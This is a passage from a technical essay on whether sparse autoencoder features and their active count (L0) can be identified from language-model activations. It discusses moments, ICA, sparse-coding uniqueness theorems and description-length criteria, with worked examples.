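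This geometry can arise through training. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call a set of directions a tight frame if the matrices $v_i v_i^\top$ add up to a multiple of the identity. Elhage and colleagues' toy network learned to arrange five features in a regular pentagon, which is another tight frame. If the features in a tight frame are equally common and equally strong, the spectrum is flat and no eigenvalue stands out.

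### What higher moments can add

The two data sets would look clearly different on a plot. When $p = 0.5$, a quarter of the inputs are at the origin and the rest are spread evenly over the six corners of a hexagon. An input with one active feature is at the tip of that feature's arrow, and an input with two is directly opposite the tip of the inactive feature's arrow. When $p = 0.1$, 73% of the inputs are at the origin, 8.1% are at each of the three corners for one active feature, and only 0.9% are at each of the three corners for two.

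This difference appears in the fourth moments. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution and large for a quantity that is usually near its mean but occasionally far from it. For a coefficient that is either 0 or $m$, it equals $1/(p(1-p)) - 6$. When the three features are added together, the excess kurtosis along any line through the origin is half that value.

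| | $p = 0.1$, $m = 5/3$ | $p = 0.5$, $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Variance along any line | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Excess kurtosis of each coefficient | 5.1 | −2 |
| Excess kurtosis along any line | 2.6 | −1 |

If every feature were either off or on at one fixed strength, we could compute $p(1-p)$ from the kurtosis and then $m$ from the variance. But real features probably vary in strength, and nobody knows the distribution in advance. Suppose each coefficient is active on every input, with an exponentially distributed strength of mean 1. Its first four moments are 1, 2, 6 and 24. A coefficient that is zero on a third of inputs, $3-\sqrt3 \approx 1.27$ on 62.2% and $3+\sqrt3 \approx 4.73$ on 4.5% has the same four moments. Activations built from three independent features of either kind therefore have the same moments up to the fourth, but the L0 is 3 with the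 first kind and 2 with the second.

Using more moments narrows the gap slowly. A coefficient's first 20 moments can match those of an exponential distribution even if the coefficient is zero on one input in eleven. Estimating a twentieth moment from data is hopeless in practice, because a few extreme inputs dominate the average.

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the branch of statistics that uses such information to find directions. It models the data as $x = As$, where the entries of $s$, the sources, are independent. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, write the data's cumulants as sums over the columns $a_j$ of $A$:

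$$\kappa_r = \sum_j \lambda_j\, a_j^{\otimes r}.$$

Cumulants are combinations of moments that add when independent quantities are summed. The array $a_j^{\otimes r}$ holds all products of $r$ entries of $a_j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the $r$-th cumulant of source $j$. Setting $r = 2$ gives the covariance formula above. For $r = 4$, the weights $\lambda_j$ reflect each source's excess kurtosis. These weights are zero for normally distributed sources, so ICA needs non-normal sources, a condition that sparse features easily meet.

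With more sources than dimensions, the higher cumulants can still determine the directions under suitable conditions. *Beyond independent component analysis*, a 2025 paper, proves related results for sources that are not fully independent, which matters for text because topics and phrasings occur together. But Wang and Seigal point out that when sources outnumber dimensions, their values on a given input can no longer be recovered. In the triangle, for example, a point at the origin may have no active features or all three.

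L0 also depends on something that ICA leaves open, the sign of each direction. Take $m = 5/3$ again but make each feature active on 90% of inputs, so that the L0 is 2.7. Write each coefficient as $c_i = m - c_i'$, where $c_i'$ equals $m$ on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Because the arrows sum to zero,

$$\sum_i c_i v_i = m\sum_i v_i - \sum_i c_i' v_i = \sum_i c_i'(-v_i).$$

The same activations therefore have a second description, in which the feature vectors point the opposite way and the L0 is 0.3. The two descriptions give identical distributions, so no statistic of any order can distinguish them. In other dictionaries, the leftover term $m\sum_i v_i$ is a constant, which an SAE's bias can absorb. The only reason to prefer 0.3 is that it is sparser, and the data provide no evidence for that preference.

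Even when the higher moments contain the answer, extracting it may take a great many samples. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies directions spaced at equal angles in a plane. It assumes that the number of sources and their distribution are known, so only the rotation of the whole set has to be estimated. With ten sources of excess kurtosis 4, the data projected onto any line have an excess kurtosis of 0.6. The data are clearly not normal, but their fourth moments are the same at every rotation, and the lowest-order cumulants that depend on the rotation are of order 20. Guaranteeing an error below 4.5 degrees three times out of four takes at least about 60 million observations.

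This is close to a worst case. Their sources are symmetric about zero, so all odd moments are zero, whereas SAE latents are usually nonnegative and have informative third moments. Xiao and colleagues also show that the covariance itself can contain information about the rotation when the spacing is unequal in a known way.

### What researchers have counted in language models

Several studies have applied retention rules or random-matrix baselines to what language models compute. Their counts refer to quite different things.

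The package *semanticfa* counts groups of questionnaire items. In its main example, a language model converts each of 50 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I am the life of the party", into an embedding, a single vector of 4,096 numbers. The package then factors the 50 × 50 matrix of similarities between the statements. Because there are no respondents, it uses the embedding dimension as the sample size. For parallel analysis, it compares the matrix's eigenvalues with those from random embeddings of the same dimension.

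Parallel analysis and exploratory graph analysis both gave five factors, the number of traits the inventory is meant to measure. Kaiser's rule and the empirical Kaiser criterion gave six, and an entropy-based index gave two. The two results of six are not independent evidence, because the empirical criterion reduced to Kaiser's rule after the first factor. All the statements resemble one another somewhat, so the first eigenvalue was 29.63 out of a total of 50. With a first eigenvalue that large, the empirical criterion's next cutoff would be about 0.51, but its minimum cutoff is 1, the same as in Kaiser's rule.

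The substitution of dimension for sample size has a visible effect. The Marchenko–Pastur formula, with 50 variables and the embedding dimension as $n$, nearly reproduces the package's simulated cutoffs for three sizes of the same embedding model:

| Model size (parameters) | Embedding dimension | Simulated first cutoff | Marchenko–Pastur edge | Factors kept by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
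| 0.6 billion | 1,024 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 3 |
| 4 billion | 2,560 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 4 |
| 8 billion | 4,096 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 5 |

A longer embedding lowers the cutoff as a larger sample of people would, although its coordinates, unlike people, are not independent observations. The smallest model narrowly missed a fourth factor, with an eigenvalue of 1.370 against a cutoff of 1.372. The larger models also arrange the statements differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the rise from three to five factors comes from the cutoff alone.

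Although the number of factors was correct, the factors did not all match the traits. Three of the five corresponded mainly to single traits, but another consisted of ten negatively worded statements from four different traits. The count may be useful for designing questionnaires, but it describes how 50 sentences group together and does not show whether the embedding of one sentence contains three active features or three hundred.

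*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies parallel analysis to benchmark scores, which is even further from measuring L0. Its five factors describe how models' results differ, not anything inside a model.

The closest match to the imagined researcher's procedure is a model compression method, *RMT-KD* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025). It fits the Marchenko–Pastur distribution to the covariance spectrum of a layer's activations, keeps the directions whose eigenvalues lie above the distribution's upper edge, discards the others and retrains the narrower network. This cut the parameters of BERT-base, an older language model, by about 80% while accuracy stayed within two or three percentage points of the original. The method counts the dimensions of activation space with more variance than a fitted noise level.

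That is a sensible count for compression, but it depends on a setting. The fit starts from a chosen quantile of the eigenvalues, and a higher quantile raises the edge and removes more directions. Calling those directions "noise" can also be misleading. A trained network computes its activations deterministically, so low variance may only mean that a feature is rare. By the formula above, a feature of strength 10 that is active on one token in 10,000 has a variance of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a feature of strength 1 that is active on half of all tokens. An edge between these values would discard the rare feature, however important it is when active.

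*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) describes a second use of the Marchenko–Pastur law, in a hallucination detector called EigenTrack. EigenTrack measures how far the spectrum of activations in a sliding window of recent tokens is from the spectrum of pure noise. A small recurrent network turns this and other spectral measures into a risk score. Hallucinated passages tended to stay closer to the noise spectrum. EigenTrack does not estimate the number of factors, and its measurements describe a window of tokens, whereas L0 is counted for each token.

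Other work counts dimensions directly. *Transformers learn factored representations*, a 2026 study of small transformers, counts the principal components needed to explain a set share of the activations' variance, such as 98%. The count depends on the share chosen, sometimes heavily if the eigenvalues decline without a break. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the spectra of feed-forward layers as a power law, in which the $k$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, and gives $\alpha$ between about 1.1 and 1.3 for LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. Such a curve has no boundary between major and minor components, so the count depends on the threshold. With $\alpha = 1.2$, 46 eigenvalues exceed 1% of the largest, and 316 exceed 0.1% of it.

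*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses more than the covariance. It fits ICA to a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. ICA first whitens the data, which makes the covariance the identity and puts real activations in the same position as the triangle. It then looks for the directions along which the whitened data are least like a normal distribution.

Activations were much less normally distributed along the directions in public SAE dictionaries than along random directions, although nobody trained those SAEs for that property, and they were less normal still along the ICA directions. This is good evidence that the higher moments of real activations contain structure that eigenvalues miss, and that SAEs find some of it. It gives no estimate of L0, because ICA components have a positive or negative score on every token instead of being on or off, and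 there can be at most $d$ of them. Liu and Han start from a chosen number of components and halve it until about 95% of the components stop changing during fitting, so they do not infer the number from the data either.

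## When a sparse decomposition is unique

Suppose an activation $x = Dc$ in the dictionary model also equals $Dc'$, where the codes $c$ and $c'$ have different numbers of nonzero entries. Then the activation doesn't determine how many features are active, even if the dictionary is known. A correct L0 exists only if the data determine the decomposition, or at least if all acceptable decompositions have the same number of active features.

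The colour example shows how uniqueness can fail. Red and green at full strength add up to the same point as blue at strength −1, so a code with two entries and a code with one describe the same activation. SAE latents usually can't be negative, which rules out the blue code. The restriction doesn't help with dark red and salmon pink, because their amounts are all positive or zero.

### A known dictionary

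Let $D$ have $n$ columns of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and let $\mu$ be its coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two columns. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that if an activation has a representation with $k$ active columns and

$$k < \frac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right),$$

then every other representation of it has more than $k$.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain the proof in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*. If two different codes $c$ and $c'$ satisfy $Dc = Dc'$, then $D(c-c') = 0$, so a sum of columns of $D$ with nonzero weights is zero, which means those columns are linearly dependent. Let $s$ be the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of columns, which they call the spark of $D$. Psychometricians already used a closely related quantity, the Kruskal rank. The two codes together must have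 at least $s$ nonzero entries, so if one has fewer than $s/2$, the other has more than $s/2$.

The second step uses the coherence to show that $s$ can't be small. Suppose $p$ columns satisfy $\sum_j a_j v_j = 0$, and let $a_1$ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the inner product with $v_1$ gives

$$|a_1| \le \mu \sum_{j\neq 1}|a_j| \le \mu(p-1)|a_1|,$$

so $p \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. The spark is therefore at least $1+1/\mu$, and half of that is the bound in the theorem.

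The bound is small in practice. One synthetic benchmark for SAEs has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with a coherence of at least 0.15. The theorem then requires $k < (1+1/0.15)/2 = 3.8$, so it guarantees uniqueness for at most three active features, but the benchmark has 34 on average. Better directions wouldn't close the gap. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a lower limit on coherence, the Welch–Rankin bound:

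$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}.$$

With these numbers it is 0.035, and a dictionary with that coherence would have a guarantee for only 14 active features.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorem has to cover the worst combinations of features, and such combinations do exist. For example, a dictionary in 100 dimensions that consists of 100 spikes (vectors with a single nonzero entry) and 100 sinusoids has a coherence of 0.1. Ten equal, evenly spaced spikes add up to the same vector as ten of the sinusoids, so this vector has two representations of the same length. Bruckstein and colleagues show that uniqueness holds for such a pair of bases whenever fewer than $1/\mu = 10$ columns are active, so ten is the smallest number at which it can fail. But ten spikes at irregular positions almost never have a second representation that short.

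Coherence also gives a crude bound on the spark, because it depends only on the most nearly parallel pair of columns. If the entries of $D$ are random, any $d$ columns are linearly independent with probability 1, so the spark is $d+1$. With 768 dimensions, uniqueness then holds for up to 384 active features, far more than the benchmark's 34.

Even when a sparse code is unique, finding it by exhaustive search takes exponential time. Practical methods either add one column at a time or use basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients. Bruckstein and colleagues tried both on a random matrix with 100 rows and 200 columns. The matrix's coherence of 0.424 guarantees success for only one active column, but both methods found the right columns with up to 26 active.

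An SAE's encoder is simpler than either method. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse a similar one-pass decoder, which takes the inner product of the activation with every direction and applies a threshold. A rough calculation shows what it can do. Suppose $k$ features of strength 1 are active and the directions are random. The overlap of an inactive feature with each active one is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, with either sign, so the total interference is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. The largest interference among $n$ features is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times that. Keeping it below a threshold of ½ requires

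$$k < \frac{d}{8\ln n},$$

or about 10 active features in the benchmark. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a result of the same order, $d/\log n$, for features that are either on or off and are active at random. If every combination of features has to work, the limit is only of order $\sqrt d$.

With 34 active features, the typical interference is 0.21, so more than a hundred of the 16,384 features would exceed the threshold by chance. A better algorithm can probably recover many more active features. Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) explains its usual condition, $d \ge Ck\ln(n/k)$ for some constant $C$. For the benchmark, $34\ln(16{,}384/34)$ is about 210, so 768 dimensions are enough if $C$ is at most 3.6. The simulation with 26 active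 columns succeeded at a value equivalent to $C \approx 1.9$. An encoder's failure on this benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that the decomposition isn't unique.

Noise makes the count depend on a tolerance. If $x = Dc + \varepsilon$, an exact representation typically needs $d$ active columns, because the noise has components in every direction. We can instead count the fewest columns that get within a distance $\delta$ of the activation. Bruckstein and colleagues report that a sufficiently sparse code is then stable. With coherence 0.15 and three active features, for example, the recovered coefficients differ from the true ones by at most $4\delta$. The guarantee that the greedy method finds the right three columns also requires every active coefficient to exceed $8\delta$ in magnitude. Weaker features might be missed, or noise might be counted in their place.

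### An unknown dictionary

SAE training has to find the dictionary as well as the codes. Two ambiguities are unavoidable, though neither changes L0. We can reorder the dictionary's columns, or we can rescale a column and divide its coefficients by the same factor.

Hillar and Sommer proved that a sparse decomposition is unique under certain conditions. Suppose that every input has at most $k$ active features and that no two different codes with at most $k$ active features give the same activation. Then, with enough suitably varied inputs, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces every activation using at most $k$ columns must match the original, up to the order and scale of its columns.

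The case $k = 2$ shows why uniqueness is plausible. Inputs on which only features 1 and 2 are active lie in one plane, and inputs on which only features 1 and 3 are active lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of feature 1. An alternative dictionary has only finitely many planes, so with enough inputs it has to reproduce the same planes and therefore the same lines.

The proof requires inputs from every combination of $k$ features. One version uses $k+1$ random inputs per combination, which is 135 inputs for ten features with two active, but about $10^{106}$ for a benchmark with 16,384 features and 34 active. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. The theorem also assumes there is no noise and takes both $k$ and the dictionary size as given, which is a more serious limitation for estimating L0.

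Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, need far fewer inputs but prove something weaker. They ask when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the average L1 cost, so that no small change to it makes the codes cheaper. If $s$ randomly chosen features are active on each input, with normally distributed coefficients, a sufficient condition is

$$\sqrt{s}\,\mu < 1-\frac{s-1}{n-1}.$$

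This allows $s$ to be of order $\mu^{-2}$ instead of $\mu^{-1}$, and this order provably can't be improved in general. With $\mu = 0.15$ and 768 features in 768 dimensions, the condition holds for up to 40 active features. The number of inputs needed grows only as $n\log n$.

Wu and Yu assume noiseless data and a square dictionary, with as many features as dimensions, so the result doesn't cover superposition. They conjecture that the same order holds for larger dictionaries. Even where the theorem applies, the L1 objective may have other local minima where training could end.

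### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

The theorems about SAEs themselves require much sparser data. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study an SAE without biases whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They prove that the best solution is unique and recovers the true features if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, no two feature directions have a positive inner product, and the probability that a feature is active approaches zero. In that limit, almost every input with any active feature has only one.

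Their example of what happens otherwise reuses the triangle from the colour example. Three features are active with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so the count of active latents is 1 instead of 3. The condition on inner products is also restrictive, because at most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy it, which is 1,536 features in 768 dimensions.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of SAE by approximating the reconstruction loss with a sum over inputs that have a single active feature. The approximation requires each of the $n$ features to be active with probability at most $1/n$, so that an input has at most one active feature on average. At that limit, the bound on the approximation error is as large as the worst squared error on any input, so the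 bound is informative only when the average number of active features is well below one.

Even in this regime, zero loss doesn't imply that the SAE has found the features. Tang and colleagues show that with more latents than features, the equations for zero loss have many solutions. In one of their experiments, an SAE trained on data with four true features reached almost zero loss with directions that matched none of them. Training can also stall at a worse solution, as in their example where one latent responds to two perpendicular features, a second latent is dead, and the gradient is zero. They address these problems by fixing some latents to directions already known to be features, which adds information that sparsity alone doesn't supply.

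### Why wider dictionaries use fewer latents

These results all assume a dictionary of limited size. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studies what the usual objective favours, without assuming that sparse features generated the data. The objective is squared error plus an L1 penalty, with nonnegative codes. Dorrell analyses the optimal codes, whether or not an encoder could compute them.

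Two latents can coexist in an optimal dictionary only if the angle $\theta$ between their directions is compatible with their activity. Let $z$ be the second latent's activity after subtracting its mean and scaling so that its lowest value is −1. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range that $z$ covers while the first latent is off.

Suppose the first latent stands for dogs and the second for labradors. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range is the single value −1. Then $\cos\theta = 1$, and the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have separate "dog" and "labrador" directions that are both active on labradors, though it can have one latent for labradors and another for other dogs. If the network represents a labrador by adding two directions, the optimal dictionary uses only one latent where the true count is two.

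Dorrell checked a public SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like its training data. Violations did appear on French and German text and on computer code. This suggests that the objective shapes real dictionaries, so two latents may fail to activate together because of the training method and not because of the network.

The same penalty favours ever finer latents as the dictionary grows. Suppose an input activates two perpendicular latents with strengths 3 and 4, giving an L1 penalty of 7. A single latent pointing in the direction of the activation would reproduce it with strength 5, reducing the penalty to 5. With enough latents, the solution with the lowest penalty therefore gives every ray of data (a half-line starting from the decoder bias) its own latent, so no input has more than one active latent.

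The splitting stops early only for some datasets. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four became active, one per arm. An additional latent lowers the loss only if the reconstruction error on some input exceeds the penalty weight $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ also stops the splitting earlier. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the best bias is the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to the data points. In one dimension, a feature that is on at a fixed strength for 90% of inputs then becomes a latent that is active on the other 10%, which is an equally accurate but sparser description.

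These results are for an L1 penalty. The training loss of a TopK SAE doesn't reward using fewer than $k$ latents, so widening the SAE improves the reconstruction rather than reducing the number of active latents. In the extreme case, the unlimited dictionary of Gao and colleagues, each input has one active latent. That decomposition is uninformative, and so is one in which every latent may be active, because any $d$ linearly independent directions can then reconstruct every activation.

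### What has to be fixed

A small example shows how dictionary size and tolerance work together. Two perpendicular features with freely varying positive strengths fill a quarter of a plane. Two latents reconstruct every point exactly if both may be active. If only one may be active, we can spread more latents evenly over the quarter:

| Latents in the dictionary | Angle between neighbours | Largest squared error, as a share of squared length |
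|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 50% |
| 4 | 30° | 6.7% |
| 10 | 10° | 0.76% |
| 91 | 1° | 0.008% |

A finite number of rays cannot fill the quarter-plane, so exact reconstruction needs two active latents on some inputs. In general, if $k$ linearly independent features vary freely in strength, a finite dictionary needs at least $k$ active latents on some inputs to reconstruct every combination of strengths exactly. Without noise, the data would therefore set a minimum L0 that holds for any finite dictionary size. If some error is acceptable, the minimum depends on the number of latents in the dictionary.

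At realistic sizes, though, L0 isn't arbitrary. With one latent active at a time, an SAE would need more than $10^{25}$ latents to match every positive mixture of a single set of 34 perpendicular features to within 5 degrees. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 per latent, so it was far from having one latent per input. Merging a few features that often occur together takes far fewer latents. Under the scaling law they fitted to SAEs on GPT-4, an SAE with 32 active latents needs about seven million latents in total to match the error of one with 64 active out of a million. The fit also includes an error term that grows as $k$ falls and doesn't shrink with width, so at the sizes they tried, extra width made up for only part of the lost L0.

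The correct L0 is therefore well defined only once we choose how much reconstruction error to allow, how strong a feature must be to count as active, what signs the coefficients can have, where to put the origin, and how to count nested features. For example, a labrador could count as one feature (labrador) or two (dog and labrador).

Dictionary size is the hardest to settle, because nobody knows how many features a network has. Fixing it by convention would make the answer depend on the convention. The alternative is to let the size vary and penalize each added direction, so that a new latent is worth adding only if it shortens the codes by more than the penalty.

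## Description length and Bayesian criteria

The minimum description length (MDL) principle favours the model that allows a data set to be sent in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to send the model itself. A richer model leaves smaller errors to correct, but its parameters take more bits to send. MDL therefore penalizes both long codes and large dictionaries.

A message that describes SAE latents includes the identities of the active ones on every token, which the covariance matrix used in eigenvalue rules does not, so the message's length depends directly on L0.

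### The cost of naming latents

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to SAEs. The receiver has the decoder, and the sender transmits the latents for each token. In a dictionary of $D$ latents, naming one takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and giving its strength takes another $B$ bits, where $B$ depends on the precision required. A token therefore costs at most about

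$$\text{L0} \times (B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits.}$$

They compared three ways of sending GPT-2 activations, with $B = 7$:

| What the sender transmits | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 65 active latents out of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| All 768 entries of the activation | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One latent from a dictionary with an entry for every possible 128-token text | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |

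For the last row, the paper gives 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999, but its formula adds the two numbers. The SAE has the shortest description length with either calculation.

The comparison favors the SAE because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this slightly unfair, but the effect is large. An ideal code for the full activation that tolerates the same 7% error needs at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1/0.07) = 1.92$ bits per entry, or 1,473 bits in total. The bound also overstates the SAE's description length, because it includes bits for the order of the latents. Specifying an unordered set of 65 takes $\log_2\binom{25000}{65} \approx 648$ bits instead of 950, which lowers the SAE's total to about 1,100. With both corrections, the SAE needs about a quarter fewer bits than the dense code, rather than three quarters fewer. A good dense code would narrow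 the gap further by exploiting the unequal variances of real activations.

A short code is not necessarily interpretable. For example, GPT-2 computes its activations from text, so a receiver who has the model can reconstruct them from the text alone, which takes about 16 bits per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such codes by requiring each latent to contribute separately to the reconstruction, so that a person can understand it without knowing the others.

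### When a lower L0 costs more

To choose an SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues fix a tolerance for the reconstruction error and train SAEs of various widths that meet it. They round the latent values as coarsely as the tolerance allows, add up the entropies of the latents (the average number of bits each needs under an ideal code), and pick the SAE with the lowest total.

One experiment applied the description length criterion to SAEs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a mean squared error of 0.0150 and about 5 bits per active value. The SAE with the shortest description length had an intermediate L0, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrow SAEs with a higher L0 learned small fragments of digits. Wide SAEs with a lower L0 learned something close to whole digits, and specifying which latents were active took more bits. The L0 that minimizes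 description length therefore need not be an extreme one, but the experiment can't establish that it is the true one, because nobody knows how many strokes generated each image.

An invented example shows how the total can rise as L0 falls. Suppose that three SAEs have the same error and $B = 7$:

| L0 | Dictionary size | Bits per active latent | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 256 | 7 + 8 = 15 | 600 |
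| 20 | 4,096 | 7 + 12 = 19 | 380 |
| 16 | 1,048,576 | 7 + 20 = 27 | 432 |

Reducing the number of active latents from 40 to 20 shortens the description because the dictionary grows only 16-fold, but reducing it from 20 to 16 does not shorten it because the dictionary must grow 256-fold.

The dictionary has to grow very fast for this to happen. Halving L0 raises the bound only if the new dictionary has more than $2^B D^2$ latents, roughly enough to give every pair of old latents a separate direction at every ratio of strengths. If the old dictionary has a million latents, the threshold is about $10^{14}$. By Gao and colleagues' scaling law, going from 64 active latents to 32 takes a dictionary of only about seven million latents, which lowers the bound from 1,724 bits to 952. At trainable sizes, the criterion would therefore probably keep favouring a lower L0 and a wider dictionary.

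Correlated features can also make the cheapest description differ from the true one. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two on/off features, A and B. An SAE can give each a latent, or it can use three latents that are never active together: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both. The second option always has a lower L0. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, the entropies are as follows:

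| How often both are active | L0, two latents | Bits, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.12 | 0.685 |

With independent features, minimizing description length correctly avoids the extra latent, whereas penalizing L0 alone would not. With correlated features, it gives an L0 of 0.12, although the true value is 0.20.

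The preferred number of active latents also depends on the code. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. With separate codes for each latent, "bird" and "other animal" take 0.94 bits per input at an L0 of 0.2, while "animal" and "bird" take 1.19 bits at an L0 of 0.3. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a sender can skip the "bird" latent whenever "animal" is off. This reduces the second description to 0.92 bits, making it the shorter of the two.

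In a purely theoretical paper, *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Zhang and Liu (2025) extend this idea by giving each combination of active latents its own codeword, so the model with the shortest description uses few different combinations. If only ten combinations ever occur, identifying one takes about 3.3 bits whether it contains five latents or fifty, and only the strengths need more bits as L0 rises.

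### Charging for the reconstruction error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that MDL can't pick an L0 for a given dictionary size, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. At a fixed size, a higher L0 normally means a smaller error, so few SAEs can be compared. If we include every SAE whose error is within the tolerance, the bound selects the lowest L0 that passes, so the choice of tolerance determines the answer.

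We can try to meet the objection by making the sender transmit the error as well. If we treat the errors as normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension, correcting a squared error of $E$ takes $E/(2\sigma^2\ln 2)$ bits plus a constant, and the total is

$$\frac{E}{2\sigma^2 \ln 2} + \text{L0}\times(B+\log_2 D) + \text{constant}.$$

SAEs with different errors can now be compared. For the GPT-2 SAE, using another latent adds 21.6 bits, so it shortens the total description only if it lowers the squared error by more than $30\sigma^2$. A feature perpendicular to the others must therefore have a strength above about $5.5\sigma$ to be worth including.

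Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs on a data set with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With only five active latents, an SAE with mixed features had a squared error of 2.73, and one with the correct dictionary had 4.88. Both use the same number of bits for their latents, so the wrong dictionary gives the shorter description at this L0. With 11 active latents, however, the correct dictionary has essentially no error. At $B = 7$, the six additional latents take 76 bits, which is fewer than the bits needed to correct an error of 2.73 if $\sigma$ is below about 0.16. Below that noise level, the correct SAE with 11 active latents gives a shorter description than the mixed one with five. Ruling out an L0 of 10 would require a smaller $\sigma$, because the error there is smaller.

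The repair works if we know the noise level, but a language model's activations contain no measurement noise. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, any reduction in error justifies another latent. We could instead estimate $\sigma$ from the SAE's own errors, which changes the first term to $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2 E$. Another latent in the GPT-2 SAE is then worth adding if it removes at least 3.8% of the remaining squared error. This method needs no tolerance, but it treats everything the SAE misses as unstructured noise, including features too weak for the SAE to find.

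Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, set the noise level according to how accurate the activations need to be. They degraded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, and measured how well simple classifiers worked on them. Classification and segmentation performance barely declined as long as 80% of the variance remained, but estimating depth required about 90%. They then computed description lengths at those levels, including the length needed to encode the remaining error.

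The formula also counts the bits needed to describe the dictionary. A dictionary of 25,000 directions in 768 dimensions, shared among a billion tokens, adds 0.3 bits per token. If every token had its own latent, the dictionary would add about 11,500 bits per token. This term is negligible at ordinary dictionary sizes but rules out memorizing the data.

Fel and colleagues used the formula to choose the size of blocks (groups of directions that become active together), not L0. For one of their designs, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. They warn that the minima are shallow and trust only the general finding that blocks do better than single directions. The same calculation could compare L0 values at a fixed dictionary size, which would answer the objection, but the result would vary with the task. Tightening the allowed error from 20% to 10% can add as many as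 384 bits to the correction of a given residual in 768 dimensions, which could justify many more latents.

The noise level is easier to handle in image compression. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, worked with whole-number pixel values, so their code could reproduce an image exactly. The code length counts the bits needed to describe the dictionary, the coefficients and the error. They assumed the variance of the camera noise was known, because it can be estimated from the image, and modelled the rest of the error separately. Their algorithm adds coefficients to each 8 × 8 pixel patch one at a time and stops when the total code length no longer falls, so the number of active directions can differ between patches.

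The dictionary size was much less certain. On one test image, three versions of the search ended with 170, 34 and 20 directions, with code lengths of 5.13, 5.19 and 5.22 bits per pixel respectively. The largest dictionary had more than eight times as many directions as the smallest, but its code was less than 2% shorter.

*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) builds similar penalties into training. Its objective adds to the squared error a penalty on all coefficients and, for each direction, a penalty equal to that direction's largest coefficient in the data. An unused direction adds no penalty, so training determines how many directions to keep. The user still has to set the relative weights of the penalties, which play the role of the noise level.

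### What AIC and BIC would need

AIC and BIC both require a likelihood and a count of free parameters. An SAE outputs a reconstruction, not a probability distribution, so computing a likelihood again requires an assumption about the noise.

The parameter count is a bigger obstacle because a TopK SAE has the same weights whether $k$ is 32 or 64. Both criteria therefore apply the same penalty to each and select whichever fits better, normally 64. If we instead counted the active values on each token as parameters, AIC would accept a latent that reduces the squared error by more than $2\sigma^2$. On pure noise, about 2,000 of the 25,000 latents in the GPT-2 SAE would individually pass that test, since AIC penalizes each added value but doesn't account for searching the dictionary to find it. With the description-length threshold of $30\sigma^2$, at least one latent would pass on about one pure-noise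 input in 2,000.

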